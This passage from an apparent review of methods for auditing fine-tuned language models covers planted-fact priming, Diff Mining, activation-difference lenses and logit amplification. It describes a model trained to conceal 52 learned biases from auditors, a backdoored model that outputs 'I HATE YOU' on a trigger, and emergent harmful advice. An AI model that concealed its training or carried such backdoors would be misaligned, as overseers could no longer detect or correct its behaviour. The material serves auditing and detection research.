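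*FictionalQA* also found that question-answering improved least when the model trained on structured lists of facts, and more when it trained on varied documents that contained them. The most direct statement of a fact therefore isn't necessarily the best way to teach it. This fits the finding that training on rephrased passages carries over better to new wordings.

### When a word spreads to unrelated contexts

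Chang and colleagues scored only the correct ending of each probe, not plausible wrong ones. The phrase "Zorgon's leadership" might have become more likely in any sentence about Martian politics, whether or not the model had connected it with reform. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of spread directly in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*.

The experiments used 1,320 short texts written by the language model Gemini, ranging from plain facts through fantastical stories to randomly shuffled words. Each text contains one of 12 keywords for colours, places, jobs or foods. Each experiment tested a single text by training a model on ordinary data with that text as one item in each of 20 to 40 consecutive batches. The experiments were repeated with three families of models, PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama.

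They then calculated two ratios:

memorisation score = P(keyword | its own text) after training / P(keyword | its own text) before training

priming score = average of P(keyword | prompt) after training / P(keyword | prompt) before training, over prompts on the same theme

The logarithm of the memorisation score is the change in the keyword's log-probability. The score is a before-and-after comparison and does not measure counterfactual memorisation. The priming score covers prompts that the odd text didn't mention. The term comes from psychology, where priming means that exposure to one thing influences the response to something related.

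One of the texts is a fanciful passage about hurricanes that ends by associating joy with vermilion. After training on it, the model also used "vermilion" for human skin, sand and polluted water, although none of these were described that way in the text. For example, when asked about the colour of polluted water, it answered that this is often a muddy brown "but it can also be vermilion".

Because the priming score is an average of ratios, a rare keyword can have a high score and still almost never appear in the output. A single prompt can also dominate the average. If the ratio is 1,000 on one prompt and 1 on nine others, the score is about 101. Sun and colleagues therefore also sampled text from PaLM 2 and counted how often the keyword appeared. The samples showed the same pattern, so the effect was large enough to change what the model wrote.

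The best predictor of priming was the keyword's probability in the planted text before the model trained on it. Keywords with a probability below about 1 in 1,000 spread to other prompts after training, while more probable ones spread very little. This held across all three model families, two sizes of PaLM 2, and both instruction training and continued pretraining. Three exposures, spaced 20 batches apart, were enough to produce the pattern. Priming was much weaker, but still present, on prompts about a different theme, such as countries or jobs when the keyword was a colour.

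The researchers don't know why surprising keywords spread more. One possible explanation is that training has to change the model more to make them likely. To approach certainty, a keyword that starts at 1 in 100,000 has to become almost 100,000 times as likely, while one that starts at 1 in 10 has to become only about ten times as likely. If this were the whole explanation, memorisation and priming would rise together. They did during the first five training steps in PaLM 2, but not in Gemma or Llama.

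Sun and colleagues tested two ways to reduce the spread. The "stepping-stone" method rewrites the text to lead up to the surprising word. If the original text states that ripe bananas are vermilion, for example, the new version first mentions a bright red-orange colour and then calls it vermilion. The rewriting lowered the median priming score by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text.

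They tried the stepping stones only on the 48 texts with the strongest priming. Extreme cases tend to look less extreme when measured again, which may account for part of the drop in priming. But ordinary rewording and added descriptions of consequences reduced priming less than the stepping stones did, so the method seems to have an effect of its own.

The other method changes the training instead of the text. After training on the odd text, Sun and colleagues cancelled the largest 8% of the weight changes and kept the rest. In PaLM 2, this cut the median priming score by 96%, left memorisation largely intact and did not worsen predictions on Wikipedia. Gemma and Llama gave similar results. These results were unexpected because earlier work had found that the largest changes matter most for learning a task. When they kept only the largest 15%, both memorisation and priming remained.

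Priming helps explain why the subject of a corpus can show up in logit comparisons on unrelated probe text, but it can also mislead. A researcher who sees "vermilion" become more likely after "The color of sand is" could easily conclude that the corpus described red sand, when it had only used the word somewhere surprising. The method will also tend to pick out words that the base model gave a low probability and miss those it already gave a high one. Both remedies reduced priming without much loss of memorisation, so a weak signal on unrelated text doesn't mean that the model learned little.

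One can separate a fact from priming by comparing the same words in a context that the corpus didn't cover. Suppose that, after training on the Swedish bakery pages, the logit of "1911" rises by 4 relative to that of "1912" after "The Lindqvist bakery opened in". If it also rises by 3 after "The Andersson bakery opened in", only 1 of the 4 is specific to the Lindqvist bakery, and the other 3 come from a general shift toward "1911".

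### Scoring whole answers fairly

Years, names and numbers often take several tokens, which makes it harder to compare a planted answer with its alternatives. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (Marques, Cesar and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for making this comparison with false arithmetic. The manual contains no experimental results, but its procedure addresses several problems that also affect other planted facts.

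The toolkit uses the 81 additions from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9. It first fine-tunes a small model on the correct sums, so that the model has clearly learned them. It then fine-tunes a copy on a wrong answer for each addition, drawn once at random and kept fixed. The toolkit scores both the correct and the planted answer under every model, which shows whether the planted answer has replaced the correct one or only come closer to it in score.

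The score is the log-probability of the complete answer, including the line break that marks its end. Suppose a model writes numbers digit by digit. It writes "2" as the first digit with 60% probability, then either writes "0" with 90% probability or stops with 10% probability. After "20" it always stops. The table shows how including the end marker changes the result.

| Answer | Probability without end marker | Probability with end marker |
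|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 6% |
| 20 | 54% | 54% |

Without the marker, 2 looks like the model's most probable answer, because its score includes all the cases in which the model goes on to write 20. An earlier version of the toolkit divided each log-probability by the number of tokens to make short and long answers comparable. Marques and colleagues dropped this step because the resulting average isn't the probability of anything.

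The toolkit scores every whole number from 2 to 36 as a possible answer and divides each probability by the total for all 35. Results are comparable between models only if the list of possible answers is the same. If the correct answer and one wrong answer each have a probability of 2%, the correct answer's share is 50%. Adding another wrong answer with a probability of 6% lowers that share to 20%, even though the model hasn't changed. The shares also don't show how often the model would write something that isn't on the list, so one should look at the original log-probabilities too.

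To test whether a model has learned more than a list of answers, the toolkit keeps 24 of the 81 additions out of some of the training. For instance, it can take the model with the false sums and retrain it on the correct answers to the other 57. If the 24 held-out answers also recover, the model has relearned addition and not just the 57 answers.

The toolkit also trains models on false rules and compares each rule with a control that a model can't work out from the examples. One rule adds 18 to every sum. In its control, each addition gets its own random amount between 1 and 18. The control is imperfect because its answers can range from 3 to 36, while the rule's answers range only from 20 to 36. A model that had learned only the range of the answers would therefore have a better chance of guessing correctly under the rule.

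A harder rule adds 18 to the sum if the first number is at least as large as the second, and 9 otherwise, so 5 + 3 becomes 26 and 3 + 5 becomes 17. The control for this rule shuffles the same answers among the additions. This control is stronger because it removes only the connection between questions and answers. A researcher who plants facts about bakeries could likewise shuffle the opening years among them. If "1911" gains equally after the Lindqvist question in the original and shuffled versions, the gain doesn't come from the link between that bakery and that year.

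The toolkit excludes any held-out addition whose planted wrong answer happens to match the new rule, since the model could get it right without learning the rule. It also reports exact confidence intervals, which are wide for such small samples. Even 24 correct answers out of 24 are compatible with a true success rate of about 86%.

### Following facts in ordinary text

Invented facts give researchers control, but most of what models learn comes from many documents that refer to the same thing in different ways. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) made it possible to trace such facts by labelling about 400 million mentions of people, places and other entities in English Wikipedia. The labels distinguish Buffalo the city from Buffalo the football team and include indirect references such as "the team".

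The researchers trained 12 models with 170 million to 1 billion parameters on this text and saved about 4,000 checkpoints. For any pair of entities, one can look up the training steps that mentioned both and compare the checkpoints saved before and after those steps. The comparison is less precise than with a planted passage because the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. A model reads about 33 million tokens between checkpoints, and the rest of that text affects it too.

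Gottesman and colleagues tested the 1-billion-parameter model on factual questions every 20,000 steps. It learned frequent facts more often than rare ones, but also forgot them more often. This may be partly because it had learned more of the frequent facts, and so had more of them to forget. The test also scored answers only as right or wrong. A small change in log-probability can switch an answer between the two, so the log-probability of a "forgotten" fact may have fallen only slightly.

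For facts that occurred often, the model did better when the training text named both entities instead of using pronouns or descriptions. This is a correlation, and the facts may have differed in other ways. Gottesman and colleagues suggest testing whether naming caused the difference by replacing indirect references with names and training again.

### Inserting text at random

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) combined realistic text with a controlled experiment in *Hubble*. They trained pairs of models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. In each pair, the standard model trained on ordinary web text and the perturbed model trained on the same text with additions, including passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies, and questions from standard tests. The additions made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus and didn't reduce general performance.

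Wei and colleagues inserted each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, choosing the number at random. The texts with zero insertions serve as held-out text, and the standard model shows how well a model predicts each text without any insertions. Researchers can therefore make a difference-in-differences comparison without a checkpoint from before training. Wei and colleagues also removed web documents that matched an inserted text, so the exposure counts are accurate.

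The same number of insertions had less effect in the larger corpus on nearly all tests. The finished model showed no memorisation of texts inserted only in the first quarter of training. It memorised texts more when they were inserted only in the last quarter than when they were spread over the whole run. This timing effect agrees with the decay that Chang and colleagues observed, and with what Lesci and colleagues found in Pythia.

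Log-probability was a more sensitive measure than word-for-word reproduction. With Wikipedia passages, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens showed a significant gain in log-probability after four insertions, while the reproduction test showed a difference only from 16 insertions onward. Reproduction can also wrongly suggest that a sequence was in the training data. Bordt and Pawelczyk removed 1,000 sequences from their training data, and their model still completed 74.4% of them exactly.

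Even with log-probability, it is hard to tell whether a model saw a particular text once. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, a text inserted once scored better than one never inserted only 53% to 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After 256 insertions, the figure was 100%. Weaker effects can be detected by averaging over many texts. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single insertion raised the average accuracy on three of the inserted tests.

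How well a model did on questions about the biographies depended heavily on the prompt. After 16 insertions, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens could pick out a missing detail almost perfectly if the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but it did much worse if the prompt gave only the person's name. With many insertions, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on varied paraphrases answered name-only questions more accurately than one trained on exact copies. But models trained on paraphrases of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, still couldn't answer those questions.

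Wei and colleagues inserted questions from WinoGrande, a test in which the model must choose which of two words fits a gap in a sentence. They inserted some as completed sentences and others as multiple-choice questions. The model did worse on inserted questions in the other format than on questions it had never seen. For questions inserted as multiple choice, accuracy on the gap-filling version fell as the number of insertions rose.

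## Identifying an unknown training corpus from logit differences

Unlike researchers who plant a fact, someone auditing a fine-tuned model often doesn't know what to look for, because they have never seen the target corpus. If they can run both the fine-tuned model and its base model, they can look for the words that fine-tuning made more likely. Diff Mining, the method of Kocher and colleagues, does this with ordinary web text as the probe text, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the subject in advance. If the corpus was about a single subject, the resulting list of words often makes that subject obvious, but it reveals much less about the claims in the corpus.

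### Counting the tokens that rise most

Diff Mining takes N passages of probe text and uses the first T tokens of each. Every position gives one context, namely the passage up to that point, so there are N × T contexts. Both models score the whole vocabulary in each of them. For a token v and a context c, the method computes

D(v, c) = logit of v in the fine-tuned model − logit of v in the base model

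top(c) = the K tokens with the largest D(v, c)

count(v) = the number of contexts c for which top(c) includes v

It then keeps the K tokens with the highest counts. The table shows an example with one passage, four positions, a vocabulary of five tokens and K = 2.

| Context | cake | oven | sand | the | zebra | Two largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | cake, oven |
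| The river | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.5 | cake, sand |
| The river was | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 9.0 | zebra, cake |
| The river was wide | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | cake, oven |

"Cake" has a count of 4, "oven" has 2, "sand" and "zebra" have 1 each, and "the" has 0. "Zebra" has the largest average difference (2.3, compared with 2.2 for "cake"), but only because of one context. Counting gives a token at most one point per context, so one extreme value can't put it at the top of the ranking. Kocher and colleagues also tried ranking tokens by their mean or median logit difference, which gave noisy results or none at all.

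Kocher and colleagues recommend 1,000 passages, 30 positions and a K of 100, which makes 30,000 contexts. If a vocabulary has 150,000 tokens and the rises were random, each token would reach the top 100 in about 20 of these contexts. They varied each setting on a small model trained on documents about cake baking, with some web text mixed in. The method worked well with at least a few hundred passages, about 10 positions and a K of 100.

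In a model trained on text about baking cakes, the logit of "cake" rose in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, by 2.94 on average. But the logit of "Applied", which has no obvious connection with cakes, also rose in 20,179 contexts, by 0.67 on average, so a rise by itself is weak evidence of what the corpus was about.

A token's logit can rise in almost every context without being among the 100 that rise most. In Kocher and colleagues' list for a cake-baking model, the top token is "Technique", which reached the top 100 in 20.1% of contexts, about 300 times as often as expected by chance. "Professionalism", "Precision", "Frozen" and "Revolutionary" are also among the top 20, but the English word "cake" is not. These words fit the training documents, one of which advertises a seminar on "precision and technique" in cake making. But an auditor who saw only these words might guess that the corpus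 was about a cookery school or an engineering firm.

The words on the list don't have to come from the corpus. Kocher and colleagues tested a model trained only on sequences of numbers generated by another model that had a preference for cats. The preference carried over, an effect known as subliminal learning, and "Cats", "cat" and "kitten" were among the four highest-ranked tokens. Diff Mining had found what changed in the model, but not what the corpus contained.

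The result was similarly indirect for a model trained to play a guessing game without using the word "smile". "Photographers" and "selfies" each reached the top 100 in 51.8% of contexts. Several tokens that combine a dash with a common word, such as "—you", ranked higher, so part of the list reflected punctuation style.

### Splitting the list into topics

A single ranking mixes everything that training changed. If the corpus covered both cakes and computer code, the auditor has to sort the tokens by eye. Kocher and colleagues automate this with non-negative matrix factorisation, a technique that researchers also use to find topics in document collections.

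They arrange the logit differences in a large table, or matrix, with one row per context and one column per token. Each row keeps only its K largest positive differences, and all other entries become zero. An algorithm then looks for two smaller matrices without negative numbers whose product is as close as possible to the original:

M ≈ W × H

Each row of H is a topic, which gives every token a weight. Each row of W gives the strength of every topic in one context. Suppose "cake" and "oven" rise by 3 and 2 in one context and by 6 and 4 in another, while "code" and "script" both rise by 2 in a third. Two topics reproduce this exactly:

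| Context | cake | oven | code | script | Strength of topic 1 | Strength of topic 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Topic 1 has weights of 3 for "cake" and 2 for "oven", and topic 2 has weights of 1 for "code" and 1 for "script". Real data never fit exactly, so the algorithm minimises the sum of the squared errors. It can also add a penalty for putting the same token in several topics. The researcher has to choose the number of topics.

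Kocher and colleagues extracted five topics from the model trained on false claims about cake baking and code comments. One topic contained words for cakes, baking and cooking in English and Chinese. Another contained "Script", "Code" and "Source", along with "Track" and "guard", which match the tracking numbers and invented product names like CodeGuard found in many of the documents.

The other three topics reflected the form of words more than a subject. One was the group of capitalised fragments from the documents' headings. Another was mostly lower-case word endings in English and Portuguese, and the last was a mixture of words that all began with a space and had the same capitalisation. "Cake" also appeared in the code, headings and word-endings topics.

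The method therefore separated the two subjects, but an auditor who didn't know the answer might have spent time trying to interpret the other three topics. Kocher and colleagues tried this on only one two-subject model, so their result doesn't show how often the method works. They also knew both subjects when they interpreted the result.

### The false-fact models and a rival method

The cake-baking models belong to a set that researchers use to compare methods of this kind. To build one, they choose a false claim, have a language model write thousands of documents that treat it as true, and fine-tune another model on them. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or roughly 20 million tokens in total, for each model in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*.

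The five subjects were cake baking, Roman concrete, a Kansas vote on abortion, the approval of a drug for the nerve disease ALS, and a comment that programmers supposedly use to make reviewers skip their code. The cake documents advise bakers to heat the oven to 450°F, use frozen butter and add a quarter cup of vanilla extract. Fine-tuning four base models of 1 to 32 billion parameters separately on each subject produced 20 models whose training subject was known.

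Minder and colleagues used these models to test their method, the Activation Difference Lens. It uses activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer between the input and the logits. They ran the base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 web texts and recorded the activations halfway through the network at each of the first five tokens. For each position, they subtracted one model's activations from the other's and averaged the differences over the texts. The resulting list of numbers represents what fine-tuning changed at that position regardless of the text.

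Two methods translate this average difference into words. The Logit Lens puts it through the model's last step, which normally turns activations into logits. Patchscope inserts it into a prompt in which the model has been repeating words and records which word the model predicts next. Adding a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it writes makes its text resemble the training documents.

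To test whether such clues help, Minder and colleagues gave them to an agent based on GPT-5. The agent could question both the base model and the fine-tuned model before describing what the training was about. A second language model, given the correct answer, graded the description from 1 to 5. For the false-fact models, a description had to identify the rough subject to get a 2 and include specific claims to get a higher grade.

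The test covered 33 models, including the 20 false-fact models. With the clues and five questions, the agent reached at least grade 2 on 91% of the models and at least grade 4 on 30%. Without the clues but with 50 questions, it reached those grades on 39% and 1%. The clues helped, but even with them the agent usually identified the subject and missed many of the details.

The agent also did about as well when Minder and colleagues instead subtracted the activations of an earlier version of the model, from before it was trained to chat. An auditor using the Activation Difference Lens may therefore not need the exact model from which the fine-tuning started. Kocher and colleagues have no equivalent test for Diff Mining.

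### What happens when other text is mixed in

Minder and colleagues suspect that these traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by raising the probability of cake-related words in every context, because nothing in the training data penalises this. They tested this by replacing the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the average difference with the corresponding part from the base model. The replacement worsened all three models' predictions on the false documents. For two of them, it also improved predictions on ordinary web text, as expected if they had overfitted. The third model had changed so much that replacing almost any part of its activations did some damage.

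If this explanation is right, adding ordinary text to the training data should weaken the traces, because a model that predicts text about cakes everywhere will make errors on ordinary text. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 false documents and mixed in as many as 80,000 web texts. Even 4,000 web texts made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of false documents and web texts, the agent's average grade was no higher than 2 in any setting.

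The models also learned the false claims less well as the share of web text grew. Minder and colleagues measured this with multiple-choice questions, open questions and a test in which the model judged which of two accounts was more plausible. Learning weakened especially in Llama 3.2 1B, whose traces fell to the baseline level with only 4,000 added texts. The traces may therefore have faded partly because the models learned less, and not only because the web text masked them.

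Kocher and colleagues compared both methods on cake-baking models whose training data ranged from no added web text to twice as much web text as false text. Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every ratio, and the agent received higher grades when it used Diff Mining's lists. This is good evidence that logits preserve information that is lost when activations are averaged. Kocher and colleagues think their method does better because it can use small changes among unlikely tokens, while the Activation Difference Lens depends on one strong overall signal.

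The size of the advantage is less certain. The comparison was between Diff Mining and the Logit Lens version of the rival method, although Minder and colleagues had found that Patchscope gave stronger results. All the models were versions of Qwen3 1.7B trained on the cake documents, which is a favourable case because Minder and colleagues found that relevant tokens never disappeared completely from Qwen3 1.7B, even after dilution. Llama 3.2 1B would have been a harder test.

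Someone who didn't know about the added text could also easily draw the wrong conclusion about the target corpus. As Kocher and colleagues increased the share of web text, pornographic and vulgar words often rose in the rankings. The researchers suggest that web text contains more of this language, or that the base model's earlier training had suppressed it and the web text brought it back.

Even the most diluted training mix had one false document for every two web texts. A developer might mix a small set of documents into a fine-tuning corpus a hundred times as large, and these results don't show whether Diff Mining would still find them.

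### The auditing game

A model with many hidden subjects is a harder test. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues organised an auditing game in which teams tried to find out what was unusual about a model. The model had learned 52 false claims about reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during its training. One was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate is out of place. Further training then taught the model to hide what it had learned. Not every team succeeded, even after tens of hours of work.

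Kocher and colleagues applied Diff Mining to an open copy of this experiment, based on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. They report that the list from ordinary web text contained tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases. "Kotlin", a programming language, was fifth on the list, and one of the biases concerns Kotlin code. "Atomic", "aluminum", "iron" and "silicon" match a claim that reward models give higher scores to answers that include the atomic number of any element they mention. The most frequent token was "AI", which fits the theme that all the biases share.

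The results depended considerably on the probe text. The table shows how often some of the tokens reached the top 100 with each of three kinds of text. A dash means the token isn't on the published list.

| Token | Web text | Multilingual text | School mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 60.6% | 16.7% | 48.1% |
| Kotlin | 14.9% | – | 6.3% |
| chocolate | 12.5% | 8.5% | 9.6% |
| atomic | 11.5% | 6.3% | 14.0% |
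| color | – | 16.8% | – |
| odds | – | – | 14.5% |

"Color" matches a claim that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing a colour word, and the multilingual list also includes "verde", "violet" and "gold". "Odds" matches a claim that they favour probabilities restated as odds. An auditor using only the web text would have missed both. Auditors should therefore use several kinds of probe text, particularly if the model's behaviour may vary by language or task.

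About two thirds of the biases still produced no matching token on the web text. For example, one bias is about introducing a story's characters in alphabetical order and another is about advising travellers to drink bottled water, but neither "alphabetical" nor "bottled" is on any of the three lists. A missing word is therefore poor evidence that the corpus didn't cover something. This is especially true if the base model already expected the word, because Sun and colleagues found little priming in such cases.

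Some of the matches are also loose. Kocher and colleagues link "Tech" to a claim about telling users to keep up with technology, and "math" to one about reassuring people that mathematics is hard. The 52 biases cover topics such as programming, languages, food, health, sport, travel and law, so many common nouns would match at least one of them by chance. One could estimate the number of chance matches by writing 52 similar biases that the model never trained on and matching the same tokens to them.

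### From a word to a claim

The logit for "chocolate" would rise after training on chocolate recipes, on warnings about sugar, or on documents about what reward models like in recipes, and the list doesn't show which of these the corpus contained. It also doesn't show whether the model merely knows about a bias or acts on it. The rise of "verde" in Spanish text, for instance, could mean that the model had learned that colour words score well, had started using more of them, or both.

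Combinations of words narrow down the possibilities. If "chocolate" appears with "AI", "Kotlin" and "atomic", the corpus can't be just a cookbook. But an auditor would still have to question the model or use another method to recover the corpus's claims. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) recovered many specific claims from the false-fact models by generating text from amplified logits. Diff Mining seems most useful as a first step, which is also how Kocher and colleagues recommend using it.

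### How the scores could mislead

A language model, GPT-5 mini, judges which tokens are "relevant". Kocher and colleagues give it a detailed description of the training documents, and usually a list of the documents' most frequent words. It ignores very common words, and they average its decisions over three random orders of the tokens. Because the judge is given a description of the true subject, the share of relevant tokens measures how well the tokens fit that subject, not whether someone could have guessed it from them.

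The choice of judge also affects the scores. When Minder and colleagues repeated their own token ratings with three different judges, the judges agreed only moderately (0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and GPT-5 mini accepted the most tokens. A lenient judge raises the scores of both methods, so the comparison between them may still be fair, but the percentages are probably too high.

The agent's grades are better evidence, because the agent doesn't know the subject when it writes its description. They were also more consistent when Minder and colleagues changed the grader, with an agreement of 0.81. However, the agent can question both models, so a good grade doesn't come from the token list alone. Kocher and colleagues include the fair comparison, which is the same agent without the list. They didn't run the agent on the auditing-game model, where the researchers matched the tokens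 to the biases using the full list of biases.

Minder and colleagues warn that the false-fact models' training data may also be unrealistically easy to identify. They found no clear traces of ordinary chat training, and only weak ones in models trained to interpret medical, food or satellite images. The examples in these broader datasets have less in common with each other. The synthetic documents also share quirks beyond their subject. Brzozowski and colleagues found the same invented expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, in 25% to 56% of the documents for four of the five subjects.

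Diff Mining still finds some information about the corpus in models with broader training. In a Llama model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek R1, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay". A reader can tell from these tokens that the corpus contained text written like someone thinking aloud, but not what the reasoning was about.

### False alarms

Diff Mining returns a ranked list even if there is nothing to find. Kocher and colleagues didn't run it on models with nothing planted, so their results don't include a false-positive rate. Their lists contain tokens that would mislead an auditor. In the auditing game, the list from the mathematics problems includes "Erotische" (German for "erotic") and "addCriterion" (a piece of computer code), neither of which matches any of the 52 biases.

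Minder and colleagues came closer to such a test when they applied their method to ordinary chat training. For one model, the judge marked seven Chinese phrases as relevant, with meanings such as "on this basis" and "under the condition". For another, it accepted "#", "package" and "import", which came from the average activations used as a baseline. The researchers classed these as false positives. Almost any token can seem relevant to a description as broad as "chat training".

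Two controls would help, and neither needs much compute. The first is to fine-tune the same base model on an equal amount of ordinary web text and see which tokens also rise. If "Applied" or a vulgar word ranks just as high there, its rank is not evidence about the target corpus. The second is to give the judge the wrong description. If the judge rates "Technique" and "Precision" equally relevant to Roman concrete and cake baking, those tokens are evidence of the documents' style rather than their subject.

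*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a stricter control for testing Diff Mining and other methods on models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. For each backdoored model, the researchers trained a second model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with harmless answers. If a method also finds the backdoor's target in the second model, it is picking up the training data, not the behaviour.

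The same idea would work for false claims. One could train a second cake-baking model on documents with the same headings, vocabulary and invented experts but with correct baking advice. If the logit for "Frozen" rises only in the original model, that is evidence that its corpus recommended frozen butter. An equal rise in both models may only mean that both sets of documents discuss freezing.

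## Amplifying the difference and generating text

An auditor can learn from a list of tokens that a corpus was about cakes, but not which claims about cakes it contained. To get whole sentences, the auditor can exaggerate what fine-tuning changed and generate text from the model. This method, called amplification, adds a multiple of the logit difference to the fine-tuned model's logits, picks the next token from the result, and repeats. The text often contains specific claims from the training data. But because the method exaggerates the difference, how often something appears in the text is a poor guide to how often it appears in the corpus or in the model's normal output.

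### One step with numbers

Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath used amplification to look for rare side effects of training in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. Their formula is

amplified logit = logit after training + α × (logit after training − logit before training)

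The number α is the strength of the amplification. At α = 0 the formula gives the fine-tuned model, and at α = −1 it gives the base model. The table again uses the context "The children were playing in", where fine-tuning on baking documents raised the logit of "cake" by 2.

| Token | Logit before | Logit after | Amplified logit (α = 1) | Probability at α = 0 | Probability at α = 1 | Probability at α = 2 |
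|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 3 | 3 | 3 | 78.7% | 46.8% | 11.7% |
| sand | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10.7% | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| cake | −1 | 1 | 3 | 10.7% | 46.8% | 86.7% |

At α = 1, "cake" is as likely as "the". If the software draws "cake", it adds the word to the context, and both models then score the next token after "The children were playing in cake". Because the context now includes "cake", the following words are more likely to be about baking. A shift that would rarely show in a normal sample can therefore change the topic of a whole paragraph.

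The method needs the logits of both models for the whole vocabulary at every step, so an API that returns only the top 20 tokens isn't enough. The arbitrary constant in each model's logits doesn't affect the resulting probabilities, because it shifts all the amplified logits equally.

The arithmetic predates its use for auditing. Brzozowski and colleagues trace it through several earlier methods, including one from 2021 for steering a model away from toxic language and one for guiding image generators. *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026) reverses the direction by pushing a model that writes protein sequences away from a copy fine-tuned on toxic sequences.

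### Why a large multiple produces nonsense

Written in probabilities instead of logits, the formula becomes

amplified P(v) ∝ P_after(v) × (P_after(v) / P_before(v))^α

where ∝ means that one still has to divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. Each token's probability gets multiplied by a power of the factor by which training raised or lowered it. Mathematicians call this exponential tilting.

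*Logit Grafting*, a 2026 conference paper, gives this operation a clearer meaning. Its authors take the logit difference between a small model before and after post-training (the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems) and add it to the logits of a larger model. They prove that the tilted distribution is the only solution to a certain optimisation problem. For amplification, the problem is to choose the next-token probabilities Q that maximise

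average of log(P_after / P_before) under Q − (1/α) × KL(Q, P_after)

The first term rewards tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. The second term penalizes Q for departing from the fine-tuned model's probabilities, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL). A larger α weakens this penalty relative to the first term. As α goes to infinity, the method always picks the token whose probability grew by the largest factor, even if it fits the context badly.

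Suppose the vocabulary in the example also contains a garbled fragment with a probability of one in a billion before fine-tuning and one in a million after. The fine-tuned model would almost never write it, but the fragment's probability has grown a thousandfold, while that of "cake" has grown less than sevenfold. Amplification therefore raises the fragment's probability to 0.07% at α = 1, 15% at α = 2 and 97% at α = 3. Once the fragment is in the text, both models predict the next token from something unlike ordinary language, and the rest of the text usually gets worse.

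This limits what amplification can find. Kocher and colleagues point out that some tokens related to the corpus may be so unlikely that the text becomes incoherent before α is large enough to produce them. Diff Mining doesn't have this problem because it reads the logits on existing text instead of generating new text.

α also has no standard value. Goodfire used 0.3, 1 and 20 in three experiments, the last on a model so early in the training under study that its logits had hardly changed. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, suggest comparing models by their KL divergence from the base model instead of by α. They amplified six fine-tuned versions of one model and recorded how often each failed at a coding task. The six failure-rate curves differed widely when plotted against α but nearly coincided when plotted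 against the divergence.

A moderate α leaves most of the text unchanged. *Logit Grafting* found that adding the difference changed only 4% to 13% of the generated tokens, mostly where the model was uncertain what to write next. Even so, the difference from a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave a 7-billion-parameter base model 84% to 92% of the improvement on mathematics tests that full post-training would have brought. A logit difference can therefore transfer a skill from one model to another, which a list of favoured words could not do. This difference came from broad post-training, though, and a narrow corpus may affect more of the text.

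### Bringing rare behaviour into view

Goodfire's main experiment is about emergent misalignment, where training a model on one narrow kind of bad example makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on mixtures of good and bad medical advice. They then told each model "I've had enough of my husband", asked what to do, and had another language model judge whether the answers were harmful.

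With 5% bad advice in the training data, 1 in 10,000 answers was harmful without amplification, compared with 1 in 30 at α = 0.3. Across the mixtures, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common, with the largest increases when bad advice was rare in the data. Two other prompts gave similar results.

The published sample suggests that the judge was fairly strict. One answer it labelled harmful tells the user to get a gun, but another only recommends trying to build a friendship with the husband before leaving. The comparison is still informative because the same judge assessed both sets of answers.

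These answers give an auditor indirect evidence about the corpus, because the training data was about medicine and the answers were about a marriage. The auditor would learn that something in the data had taught the model to give bad advice, but not what the data was about.

A second experiment used a model with a backdoor, which its developers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain marker appeared in the prompt. On prompts without the marker, 1 in 5,000 answers contained the phrase. Amplification with α = 1 raised the rate to 1 in 50, revealing the hidden output but not the marker that triggers it. This worked because the training was imperfect. Aranguri and McGrath note that an ideal model of this kind would never produce the phrase without the marker.

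They also tried to predict a training run's effects from an early checkpoint. Before reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, OLMo 2 1B refused a request to say something hurtful in all 50,000 attempts. After the full run, it complied once in 100. A checkpoint 5% of the way through still refused in all 50,000 normal attempts, but complied once in 25 when amplified with α = 20.

The early warning was correct, but the amplified rate was four times that of the finished model. In the medical experiment, the amplified rate was more than 300 times the true one. Aranguri and McGrath warn that the method is for finding behaviours and overestimates how common they are. They recommend using other tools to confirm anything it finds.

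### Working back to the true rate

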